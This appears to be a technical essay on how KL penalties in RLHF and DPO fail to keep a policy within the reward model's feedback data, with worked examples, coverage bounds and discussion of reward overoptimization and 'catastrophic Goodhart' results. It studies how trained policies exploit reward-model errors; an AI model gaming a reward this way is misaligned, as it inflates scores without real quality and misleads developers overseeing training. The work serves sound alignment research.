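A developer who downloads a finished reward model cannot choose its feedback data. Liu and colleagues, for example, assembled 81,973 pairs from seven public datasets. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models wrote the responses in 73% of the pairs, and half of those pairs concern mathematics, while creative writing accounts for only 1.3%. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the Llama pairs. People labelled only 17% of the full dataset.

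While filtering the data, Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter models. They suspected that ArmoRM was biased because the larger models' responses differed from its training data. When selecting pairs, they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models, which restored the order they expected. The adjustment did not change which response in a pair counted as better, so those labels still come from a reward model that may have been scoring responses unlike those it was tested on.

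Liu and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. The larger model scored 93.8%. Later versions scored as high as 96.8%, but they write that it is unclear whether such scores reflect overfitting or a better signal for RLHF.

The reward model's user supplies the policy and the reference. If they fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the reference probably resembles the model that generated many of the labelled responses. The reference may have generated none of those responses if they start from another company's newer model. All the models that generated responses date from 2024 or earlier, so the mismatch may grow as developers apply the same reward model to newer models.

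### The reference in direct preference optimization

DPO makes it easy to use pairs from any source, because training never needs to sample from the policy. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

with y_w and y_l as in the reward model's loss. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. The formula does not require the reference to have written either response. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. This holds whether the reference often produces such responses or almost never does, so the starting loss gives no warning of a mismatch.

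The loss also leaves the policy's probabilities on unlabelled responses undetermined. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses. A labeller preferred A to B, and nobody labelled C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Two policies can then have the same DPO loss:

| | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unlabelled) | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
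| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

Both policies make A three times as likely as B, and the loss depends only on that ratio. But Policy 2 usually gives the response that nobody labelled. In practice, the training algorithm and how the network generalizes determine which of the many policies with the same loss emerges.

Rafailov and colleagues anticipated that the reference might not match the data. When they have the model that generated the pairs, they use it as the reference. Otherwise, they advise first fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses.

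In a simple case, training the reference to imitate the preferred responses removes most of the mismatch in responses. Suppose one model wrote both responses in every pair independently and labellers always follow the same ranking. The preferred responses then have the same distribution as best-of-2 samples, whose KL divergence from that model is log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 nats. A reference that imitated them perfectly would have the same divergence.

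The match is worse for rejected responses. A response at the 1st percentile of quality is 50 times rarer among best-of-2 samples than among the source model's ordinary samples, so the new reference would seldom produce the worst text labellers saw. Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably remove behaviours that are absent from the data. If a reference otherwise matches the preferred responses but puts 10% of its probability on unrelated text, its average fine-tuning loss is only 0.11 nats higher than a perfect match's. DPO could then make that text more common even though no labeller preferred it.

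The procedure also does not correct wrong labels or add missing kinds of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues ask how DPO policies generalize outside the data distribution compared with policies trained on an explicit reward, and what form overoptimization takes in DPO, but they leave both questions open.

### Training without a reference term

The final training stage of Tulu 3 replaced the reward model with programs that check answers, an approach the team called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction-following, and each response earned 10 points if correct and 0 if incorrect. The team still subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with β = 0.05 for the final 8-billion-parameter model. Many later recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty.

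A program that compares a final number with a known answer is not trained on preference data, so the policy has no feedback distribution to stay near. In such runs, the case for a reference term depends on its other purposes. The program can still make mistakes, such as extracting the wrong number from a long answer, so developers need to test it on the kind of text the policy produces, and KL from the starting model does not show whether they have done so.

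Runs with learned reward models, like those with automatic checkers, can use weak KL penalties. Bai and colleagues trained against a learned preference model with a KL coefficient of 0.001. KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the score. A score difference of 0.1 raises the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

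Some recent training methods instead limit drift from the sampling policy, which is the version of the model that generated the current batch of responses. PPO's limit on each update also uses the sampling policy. It compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the sampling policy, and removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond a set range. InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Tulu 3 all used a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

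This limit makes individual updates more stable, but it does not restrict the total change, because the updated policy generates the next batch. If a token's probability starts at 1% and grows by a factor of 1.2 at each update, it reaches 95% after 25 updates. Meta's team ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations. By the end of such a run, the policy could be producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, even if every update stayed within the limit.

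## How a policy can be close to the reference and far from the feedback data

Recall that the density ratio π/μ is the product of π/π_ref and π_ref/μ. Taking logarithms and averaging over responses drawn from the policy gives

KL(π‖μ) = KL(π‖π_ref) + E_π[log(π_ref/μ)]

The penalty acts only on KL(π‖π_ref). The remaining term, the mismatch term, compares the reference with the feedback data. The reference and the data stay fixed during training, but the mismatch term changes because it is an average over the policy's responses. It grows when the policy moves toward responses that the reference produces but the data lack, and shrinks when the policy moves away from them.

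### A worked example

Suppose a developer collected feedback on older models that almost never answered with a table, and now uses a newer reference model that includes a table in one answer out of ten. Call prose answers familiar and table answers unfamiliar. Training then raises the share of table answers to one half.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback data μ | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
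| Reference π_ref | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy π | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy is 0.51 nats from the reference. The mismatch term is

0.5 · log(0.9/0.9999) + 0.5 · log(0.1/0.0001) = −0.05 + 3.45 = 3.40

so KL(π‖μ) is 3.91 nats. The reference itself is only 0.60 nats from the data. With an ordinary distance, the direct route from the policy to the data could not be longer than the route through the reference, which is 0.51 + 0.60 = 1.11. KL does not obey this rule, the triangle inequality, as *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) notes for KL and several related divergences. It fails here because KL(π_ref‖μ) gives unfamiliar responses a weight of 10%, as the reference does, while the mismatch term gives them the policy's weight of 50%.

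A policy can also move away from the reference and toward the data. One that never wrote a table would be 0.11 nats from the reference and only 0.0001 nats from μ. One that wrote tables 26% of the time would also be 0.11 nats from the reference, but 1.8 nats from μ. The penalty is the same for both policies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a KL penalty with a data-based constraint in experiments, and likewise found that the region the penalty allows does not match the region covered by the reward model's training data.

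### Why training moves toward the unfamiliar responses

The direction depends on the evaluator. Suppose that tables and prose are equally good, and that the reward model scores prose correctly but gives tables 5 points too many. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a table by exp(5/β). The odds are 1 to 9 under the reference, so they become even when exp(5/β) = 9, which means β = 5/log 9, or about 2.28. Other values of β give other policies:

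| β | Probability of unfamiliar | KL(π‖π_ref) | Mismatch term | KL(π‖μ) | Mean error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.2 |
| 2.28 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.40 | 3.91 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 5.92 | 7.50 | 4.3 |

With β = 5, the policy has moved only 0.07 nats from the reference, too little to cause concern, but its KL from the feedback data has risen by 1 nat. With β = 2.28, the average score has risen by 2 points and the penalty subtracts 1.16, so the objective improves by 0.84 even though the responses are no better.

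As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's mismatch term changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under that policy, between the score and log(π_ref/μ). The term therefore rises if the evaluator tends to give higher scores to responses that are rarer in the data than in the reference's output, and falls if it tends to give them lower scores.

Overrating and underrating a format have very different consequences. If the reward model gave tables 5 points too few, the same β of 2.28 would cut their share from 10% to 1.2%, and the mean error would be only −0.06. The policy would lose a useful format if tables were good answers, but the scores on its responses would be nearly right on average. So a reward model whose errors on unfamiliar text are as often low as high can still be badly wrong on average under the trained policy, because training makes the responses it overrates more common.

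The feedback distribution has no place in the standard objective, which averages over the policy's own responses. Qiang Liu (2026), in *The Issue of Data Drifting in PPO*, analyses a different kind of update that does bring in a data source. There the policy learns from stored responses with distribution π_data, which may come from other models or from people, while the penalty still uses density ratios to π_ref. With a KL-type penalty, the solution is

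π_new(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((A(x, y) − λ(x) · π_ref(y|x)/π_data(y|x))/β)

where A is the response's score minus the reference's average score and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the typical case λ is positive, so responses that are rarer in the data than under the reference lose probability. If π_data were equal to μ in the example, tables would make up 28% of the responses instead of 50%. Qiang Liu regards this as an unwanted bias and shows how to remove it. For a policy that relies on a reward model trained on the same data, however, the bias would be in a helpful direction.

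### How much the average error can grow

KL(π‖μ) describes how unusual the policy's responses are, but a developer mainly wants to know how wrong their scores are. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's score minus the true quality. An average over the policy's responses can be rewritten as a weighted average over the feedback data, with the density ratio as the weight:

E_π[e] = E_μ[(π/μ) · e]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values. This gives

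|E_π[e]| ≤ √(E_μ[(π/μ)²]) · √(E_μ[e²])

One factor of π/μ in E_μ[(π/μ)²] turns the average over μ back into an average over π, so E_μ[(π/μ)²] = E_π[π/μ]. That is the coverage coefficient, with the feedback distribution in the denominator. The result is

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(E_π[π/μ] · E_μ[e²])

The average error under the policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the feedback data times the square root of the coverage coefficient.

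In the example, e is 0 for prose and 5 for tables. The root-mean-square error on the feedback data is √(0.0001 · 25) = 0.05, which looks excellent. The mean error is 0.5 on the reference's responses and 2.5 on the policy's. A table is 5,000 times as likely under the policy as in the data, and the coverage coefficient is

0.5 · (0.5/0.9999) + 0.5 · (0.5/0.0001) ≈ 2,500

Its square root is 50, so the bound is 50 · 0.05 = 2.5. The actual error nearly equals this bound because all of it is on the responses with the large density ratio.

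Suppose someone instead puts π_ref in the denominator, as Huang and colleagues do in a setting where the reference wrote the labelled responses. The coefficient becomes 0.5 · (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · (0.5/0.1), or about 2.8. Multiplying its square root by the error of 0.05 gives 0.08, which is 30 times too small. The mistake is to combine a density ratio relative to one distribution with an error measured on another. The root-mean-square error on the reference's own responses is √(0.1 · 25) = 1.58, and using that figure gives 2.6, a valid bound. The coverage coefficient relative to π_ref is therefore usable if the developer has measured the reward model's error on samples from π_ref.

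Like other errors on rare responses, this one barely affects the reward model's training loss. It adds 0.0004 to the average if each labelled pair is two independent draws from μ.

The example sets the zero point of the scores so that prose has no error. A different zero point would add the same constant to every error, but the mean error would still be 2 points higher for the policy than for the reference.

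### When the KL divergence is zero

A policy initialized as a copy of the reference starts with KL(π‖π_ref) = 0. The identity then reduces to KL(π‖μ) = KL(π_ref‖μ), which can be any size. In the example it is 0.60 nats, and the mean error is already 0.5. If the reference wrote tables 90% of the time, the KL from the data would be nearly 8 nats and the mean error would be 4.5, even though the KL from the reference would still be 0.

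The reference may thus lie partly or wholly outside the region where the reward model was tested. Suppose the developer tests the reward model on 1,000 held-out pairs from μ. There is an 82% chance that none of those 2,000 responses contains a table, while about 51 of the 512 responses in the policy's first training batch would contain one.

Raising β lowers the mean error toward the reference's 0.5, but not below it. To go lower, the policy would have to write fewer tables than the reference does, and the penalty discourages writing fewer as well as writing more.

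### When the usual claim is approximately true

The common claim that the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data does hold, roughly, under a condition on the reference. Suppose that no response is more than M times as likely under π_ref as in the feedback data. Then log(π_ref/μ) is never more than log M, and neither is its average under any policy, so

KL(π‖μ) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log M

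*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves the same inequality for the Rényi divergences, which include KL as a limiting case. The condition also limits the coverage coefficient, since E_π[π/μ] is at most M times E_π[π/π_ref]. With M = 2, the policy's KL from the data is at most 0.69 nats more than its KL from the reference, and the bound on the average error is at most 1.4 times as large. A developer could reasonably ignore a difference of that size, although some risks remain at a small KL even when M = 1.

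In the example M is 1,000, and the inequality gives a limit of 0.51 + 6.91 = 7.42 nats, compared with the true 3.91. Because M depends on the single worst response, it can exaggerate the mismatch. A result in *Shifted Composition III* (2024) replaces the maximum with an average over the reference's responses:

KL(π‖μ) ≤ 2 · KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_{π_ref}[π_ref/μ]

In the example, the average ratio is about 101, so the limit is 1.02 + 4.61 = 5.6 nats. The drawback is that KL(π‖π_ref) counts twice. Both inequalities describe the mismatch with a quantity that is fixed before training begins, unlike the mismatch term itself.

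Long responses make M large, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Two models that behave almost the same way can easily differ by 5% per token. If the reference gives each token of a 500-token answer 5% more probability than the data source did, the ratio for that answer is 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10¹⁰, so log M is at least 24 nats.

However, a huge M does not prove that the reward model is wrong. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph reasoning task with sequences of different lengths. The KL divergence between the training data and the trained model grew in proportion to length, but the share of responses with a density ratio above a given threshold did not. Many small differences can add up to a large KL without making any important kind of response rare. For a reward model, it also matters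 which differences affect its errors. If the error depends only on whether an answer contains a table, then only the frequency of tables matters in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and differences in wording can be ignored. But developers seldom know in advance which features the errors depend on.

These quantities may also be impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues point out that KL and coverage both require the probability of each response under the data source, which is usually unknown. For example, nobody knows the probability that a particular Reddit user would write a particular summary. If language models wrote all the labelled responses and the developer still has those models, the calculation is straightforward. The developer samples responses from the policy, computes each one's probability under the reference and under the mixture of source models, and averages the log of the ratio.

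If the reference wrote a share s of the labelled responses to every prompt, μ(y|x) is at least s · π_ref(y|x), so M is at most 1/s however long the responses are. The 52-billion-parameter reference in Anthropic's pipeline wrote about half of the responses, which would make M at most about 2. The reference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues wrote about 0.5%, so M could be as high as 200, which would add as much as 5.3 nats and raise the error bound by a factor of up to 14. Both figures assume that the reference's share was the same for every prompt, which the published counts do not establish.

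Replacing a tenth of the example's feedback with samples from the reference would reduce M from 1,000 to about 10. If the reward model kept its old scores, its root-mean-square error on the new data would be 0.50 instead of 0.05, so the mistake would be much easier to see and correct. Fitting a reward model does not require this overlap. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) makes that point about image-generation models, but adds that pairs from models close to the intended policy can make the reward more reliable where training will use it.

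### When the prompts change

So far the prompt has stayed fixed. Let ρ_label be the distribution of prompts on which people compared responses, and ρ the distribution on which the policy trains or works. The chain rule for KL splits the divergence between the policy's prompt–response pairs and the labelled ones into two parts:

KL(ρ · π‖ρ_label · μ) = KL(ρ‖ρ_label) + E_ρ[KL(π(·|x)‖μ(·|x))]

The penalty has no term like KL(ρ‖ρ_label), because it compares π with π_ref on the same prompts. A policy identical to the reference has zero KL on any set of prompts, even prompts in a language that no labeller read.

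Suppose that 99% of the labelled prompts are short questions and 1% ask for a summary of a long document, while the prompts the policy receives are half questions and half summaries. The KL divergence between the two prompt distributions, KL(ρ‖ρ_label), is then 1.61 nats. Suppose also that the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1, and that they are exact on questions but 0.5 too high on summaries. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05 on the labelled prompts, but its mean error on the policy's prompts is 0.25. This is true even if the policy is identical to the reference and the reference wrote every labelled response.

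Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that includes this effect. They define the training distribution of the reward model as ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y|x) and the distribution in deployment as ρ(x) · π(y|x), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the pair (x, y). Let J_learned be the policy's objective with the learned reward and J* the objective with the true one. Then

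|J_learned(π) − J*(π)| ≤ 𝒞 · √L

where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and 𝒞 is the square root of the coverage coefficient for prompts and responses together. Both objectives contain the same KL penalty, which cancels when one subtracts them. The bound therefore contains no β, which matters only through its effect on the policy and hence on 𝒞.

Tang and colleagues then separate the two sources of shift by showing that 𝒞 ≤ C_prompt · C_pol, with

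C_prompt = √(E_{ρ_label}[(ρ/ρ_label)²])

C_pol = the largest value, over labelled prompts, of √(E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)²])

C_prompt depends only on the prompts, and C_pol only on how far the policy has moved from the reference. In the example with summaries, C_prompt is √(0.25/0.99 + 0.25/0.01), or about 5.0, and C_pol is 1 because the policy is still identical to the reference. The bound on the mean error is 5.0 · 0.05 = 0.25, which equals the actual mean error. Keeping the policy close to the reference can bring C_pol down to 1, but C_prompt stays at 5 until someone labels more summaries.

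The theorem separates the prompts but not the responses. Tang and colleagues let the data source be a mixture of several models, yet they use the symbol π_ref both for that mixture and for the reference in the penalty. When the two differ, there is a further factor. If the reference is never more than M times as likely as the data source to write a response, the same argument gives

𝒞 ≤ C_prompt · C_pol · √M

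All of this requires the labelled data to give nonzero probability to every prompt and response that can occur in deployment. If one of those prompts has zero probability, C_prompt is infinite and the bound gives no information.

Their complete result compares the score measured in a finite evaluation with the true objective, and adds two other errors to the reward shift. One comes from sampling a limited number of prompts and responses, and the other from clipping, a common way to stabilize training by limiting the log-ratio of policy to reference to a range from −τ to τ. With 1,000 prompts, 4 responses to each, β = 0.05 and τ = 10, the sampling part of the bound is 0.14 at 95% confidence, and it falls to 0.014 with 100,000 prompts. The 0.25 in the summaries example does not fall, because more evaluation prompts make the estimate of the learned reward more precise without making that reward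 more accurate.

A developer cannot simply calculate the bound, because L compares scores with true quality, which pairwise labels do not directly reveal. The formula is more useful for deciding what feedback to collect. More labels on the existing distribution can lower L, while labels on prompts and responses closer to the policy's own can lower 𝒞. Tang and colleagues recommend both, but do not derive how to divide a labelling budget between them.

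## What a small KL leaves open even when the reference produced the feedback

Suppose the reference policy generated every labelled response, and the labelled prompts were of the same kinds that π trains on. Then μ equals π_ref, the mismatch term is zero, and KL(π‖π_ref) measures divergence from the feedback data as well as from the reference. A small KL still doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because KL is an average of logarithms and can stay low while a kind of response that labellers almost never saw becomes common.

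### The price of a rare kind of response

Divide all responses into a rare kind and a common kind. Let q be the share of rare responses under the reference and p their share under the policy. If the policy keeps the relative probabilities within each kind, every rare response has a density ratio of p/q and every common one a ratio of (1 − p)/(1 − q). Averaging the logarithm over the policy's responses gives

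KL(π‖π_ref) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Any change within a kind adds to this, so the formula gives the lowest KL at which a policy can move the share from q to p. If the reference produces the rare kind once in 10,000 responses, raising it to 10% costs

0.1 · log(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.9999) = 0.69 − 0.09 = 0.60 nats

| Share of rare responses under the policy | KL (nats) | KL per token over 200 tokens | Coverage coefficient |
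|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.003 | 101 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

Real runs often move much further from the reference than this. The final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues were 14 and 18 nats from their references, which is more than enough for a policy to write only the kind of response that its reference writes once in 10,000 samples.

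A per-token average also doesn't show where the change happened. If one token determines whether an answer will be of the rare kind, that token can account for all 3.9 nats while the other 199 contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy could substantially alter its behaviour within a small KL budget. Other changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score.

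Making the response even rarer under the reference adds little to the KL. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 10% gives a KL of 1.06 nats, only 0.46 more than for a one-in-10,000 response, although the coverage coefficient is 100 times larger. But the reward model has much less data on the rarer response. In 10,000 labelled pairs, a one-in-10,000 response appears twice on average and has a 14% chance of never appearing. A one-in-a-million response will almost certainly be absent.

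A small scoring error can be enough to make a rare response common. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, overrating a response by Δ points multiplies its odds by exp(Δ/β), so raising its probability from one in 10,000 to one half takes an error of 9.2β. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is 0.18 points, although a real run may stop before reaching the optimum.

A reference trained to imitate trusted people can also give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study a reference that is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They use algorithmic information theory to show that a KL constraint to such a reference does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that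 the result is plausibly relevant in practice, though they thought 2024 systems were too weak to fail exactly as predicted.

### Reward errors and density ratios

Huang and colleagues generalize the problem of rare responses by bounding the error in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Let ε² be the mean squared error of that difference when both responses come from the reference. If one comes from the policy instead, the change-of-measure inequality limits the mean absolute error to √(C(π) · ε²), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient.

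Labels can reduce ε, but a small KL doesn't limit the coverage coefficient C(π). One policy 0.1 nats from the reference raises a response's probability from about 1 in 6 million to 1%, which gives a coefficient of 600. Another policy at the same KL raises a response from about 4 in a trillion to 0.5%, which gives a coefficient of 6.6 million. Responses that are even rarer under the reference would push the coefficient higher still at the same KL.

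The paper illustrates the danger with one prompt and four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 1/2, and the reference produces it with probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled pairs, and a bad response has the remaining probability. One of the rare responses is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless. The developer knows all this except which rare response is which.

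There is roughly a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two candidate reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-regularized solution gives the worthless response half the time. Its average true reward is 0.25, the same as the reference's, whereas always giving the safe response would earn 0.5. A smaller β lowers the average true reward further.

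In this simple case, a larger β would help. At 0.145, the policy gives the safe response 94% of the time, because the worthless response gains less and the learned reward still identifies the bad one correctly. But Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which no β works well. Values small enough to make good use of the reward model lead to overoptimization, and larger ones leave too much probability on poor responses.

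They also show that with a stronger penalty on density ratios, the number of comparisons needed to compete with a given target policy grows with that policy's coverage coefficient. For DPO and similar KL-regularized methods, the number generally grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies that training might return. KL-regularized training may therefore fail to find a good policy even when the data cover it well.

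These results assume that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards lie in a known range, and that the set of candidate policies contains the regularized optimum. The required number of comparisons grows exponentially with the reward range, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model. The negative results are worst cases, in which ties between reward functions are resolved in favour of a bad one. They show that KL regularization offers no general protection, but they don't show that a typical run will fail.

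### How online training benefits from the penalty

The KL penalty also has good theoretical support. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can reduce the coverage that training needs, provided that training computes it on the policy's own samples. This analysis also assumes that the reference generated the labelled responses.

Global coverage requires that no policy give any response more than C times its probability under the reference. Local coverage requires this only of policies whose KL from the reference is at most κ, with a constant C_κ that can depend on κ.

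Online RLHF needs only the local condition if the learned scores are bounded. Suppose every score lies between −R and R. The reference has zero KL, so the solution to the training objective must do at least as well as the reference:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

The two average scores differ by at most 2R, so KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. The solution must therefore lie inside this KL ball, and coverage of policies outside it doesn't matter. Song and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall on the true regularized objective is at most a constant times C_κ · √L, where κ = 2R/β and L is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference's responses.

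DPO lacks this protection because it never samples from the policy during training. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference produces only the first two. If β is 0.1 and the scores implied by the DPO policy are 0.01 too low for both covered responses, the policy gives each of them about 90.5% of its optimal probability, which leaves about 9.5% for the third response. The errors on the labelled data are tiny, but the policy's KL from the reference is infinite. In online RLHF, the policy would sometimes generate the third response, and the KL penalty would discourage it.

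Song and colleagues also tested the idea by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabelled samples from the policy. They trained models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For the larger model, the penalty reduced the KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The smaller model's KL fell from 45 to 27 nats, and its win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These results were still worse than published results for PPO, so the online penalty does not explain all of online RLHF's advantage.

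The guarantee is useful only if C_κ is reasonably small, and Song and colleagues point out that density ratios can be exponentially large even when the KL is bounded. This makes the condition very demanding for long text. Suppose the reference gives a particular 200-token answer a probability of e^(−200), or an average of 37% per token. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference has a KL of only 1.9 nats from the reference, yet the density ratio for that answer is about 10⁸⁵. Local coverage, taken literally, includes this policy. The condition is more plausible if it applies only to policies that training might reach, but then someone has to establish which policies those are.

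*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* relies on the same local condition. Its KL constraint determines which policies the data must cover but does not ensure that the data covers them. The version of the algorithm that has a proof rejects any update that would take the policy outside the KL ball. The policy then falls short of the best policy in the ball by at most the coverage constant times its root-mean-square error on pairs of reference responses. If the error is 0.05 and the constant is 1,000, the bound is 50, which is too large to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem does not apply to the practical version, which takes smaller steps when a length-normalized estimate of the policy's drift gets too high but does not enforce the KL limit.

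Song and colleagues leave open whether online RLHF could work with even less coverage. They conjecture that it is not enough for the data to cover the optimal policy, because a small KL does not make training suitably cautious about rare responses. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that coverage of the optimal policy is necessary and sufficient for learning in a simpler setting, where the reference again generated the data. That result does not settle the conjecture, which is about what the standard RLHF procedure achieves rather than whether the problem can be learned.

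### Errors with heavy tails

How much a given KL can change the average score also depends on how often extreme scores occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and examines what the KL penalty guarantees under different distributions of that error among the reference's responses.

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Incomes and financial returns are common examples. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values become rare much faster.

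Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 10/t to responses that score above t and otherwise keeps the reference's relative probabilities. Those responses add at least 10 points to the average score, whatever the value of t. The two-outcome formula gives the KL for two kinds of tail:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t under the policy | KL if the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the reference exceeds t with probability e^(−t) (light tail) |
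|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with less and less KL by producing more extreme responses less often, while the KL required stays near 10 nats with the light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that under a heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL.

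If true quality has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the reference, because a KL close to zero can barely change the average of a light-tailed quantity. Almost all of the gain in score must then come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a run with a fixed β would more likely end with a high score and a high KL, and that true quality might then improve. They are more worried about runs that adjust β to reach a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Bounding the scores prevents the problem, but it can introduce new errors if the true stakes are extreme, as they are for an agent that trades stocks.

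Their result is much more favourable for light tails. If true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reward model's errors reduce the gains but do not eventually reverse them.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a 7B Llama chat model. The Llama responses' scores looked approximately normal, and so did the Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify but were consistent with a light tail.

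Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under the Llama model was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed pattern, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

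Even when a reward model's errors have light tails, a small KL can allow a large rise in the average error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) confirms that light tails make it possible to derive guarantees from KL, but the strength of such a guarantee depends on the whole distribution. If errors are normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of it can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K). The earlier reward model that overrates tables by 5 points has a bounded error, so its tail is light. If the reference writes tables as rarely as the feedback data contain them, the formula for normal errors would limit the rise to 0.14 points at 3.9 nats. But a policy at that KL can write tables half the time, which raises the average error by 2.5 points.

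The independence assumption is also doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate it, and they show that weaker assumptions can fail. In one example, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for responses within one standard deviation of the mean and zero for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses that pass it levels off at 1 standard deviation, though a footnote in the paper gives the limit as 0.

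### Overoptimization when the data match

Gao and colleagues (2022) tested the matched case. They sampled both responses in each labelled pair from the policy and measured KL from the policy's starting point, so the feedback responses came from essentially the same policy as the reference. The gold score still rose and then fell, so overoptimization can occur without a mismatch between the reference and the feedback data.

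They attribute the fall mainly to the policy's responses moving outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model could learn to favour length even where extra length no longer helps. Simple noise would not explain the fall, because if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about these experiments, and think the most likely explanation is that errors and true quality were not independent.

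The KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping would. At any given KL, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but no better gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. PPO's own limit on each update still slowed the policy's movement, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

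It is tempting to take the KL at which the gold score peaked and use it as a safe limit elsewhere. But the peak depends on constants that Gao and colleagues had to fit for each setting. Their formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d) with d the square root of KL, peaks when

KL = exp(2a/b − 2)

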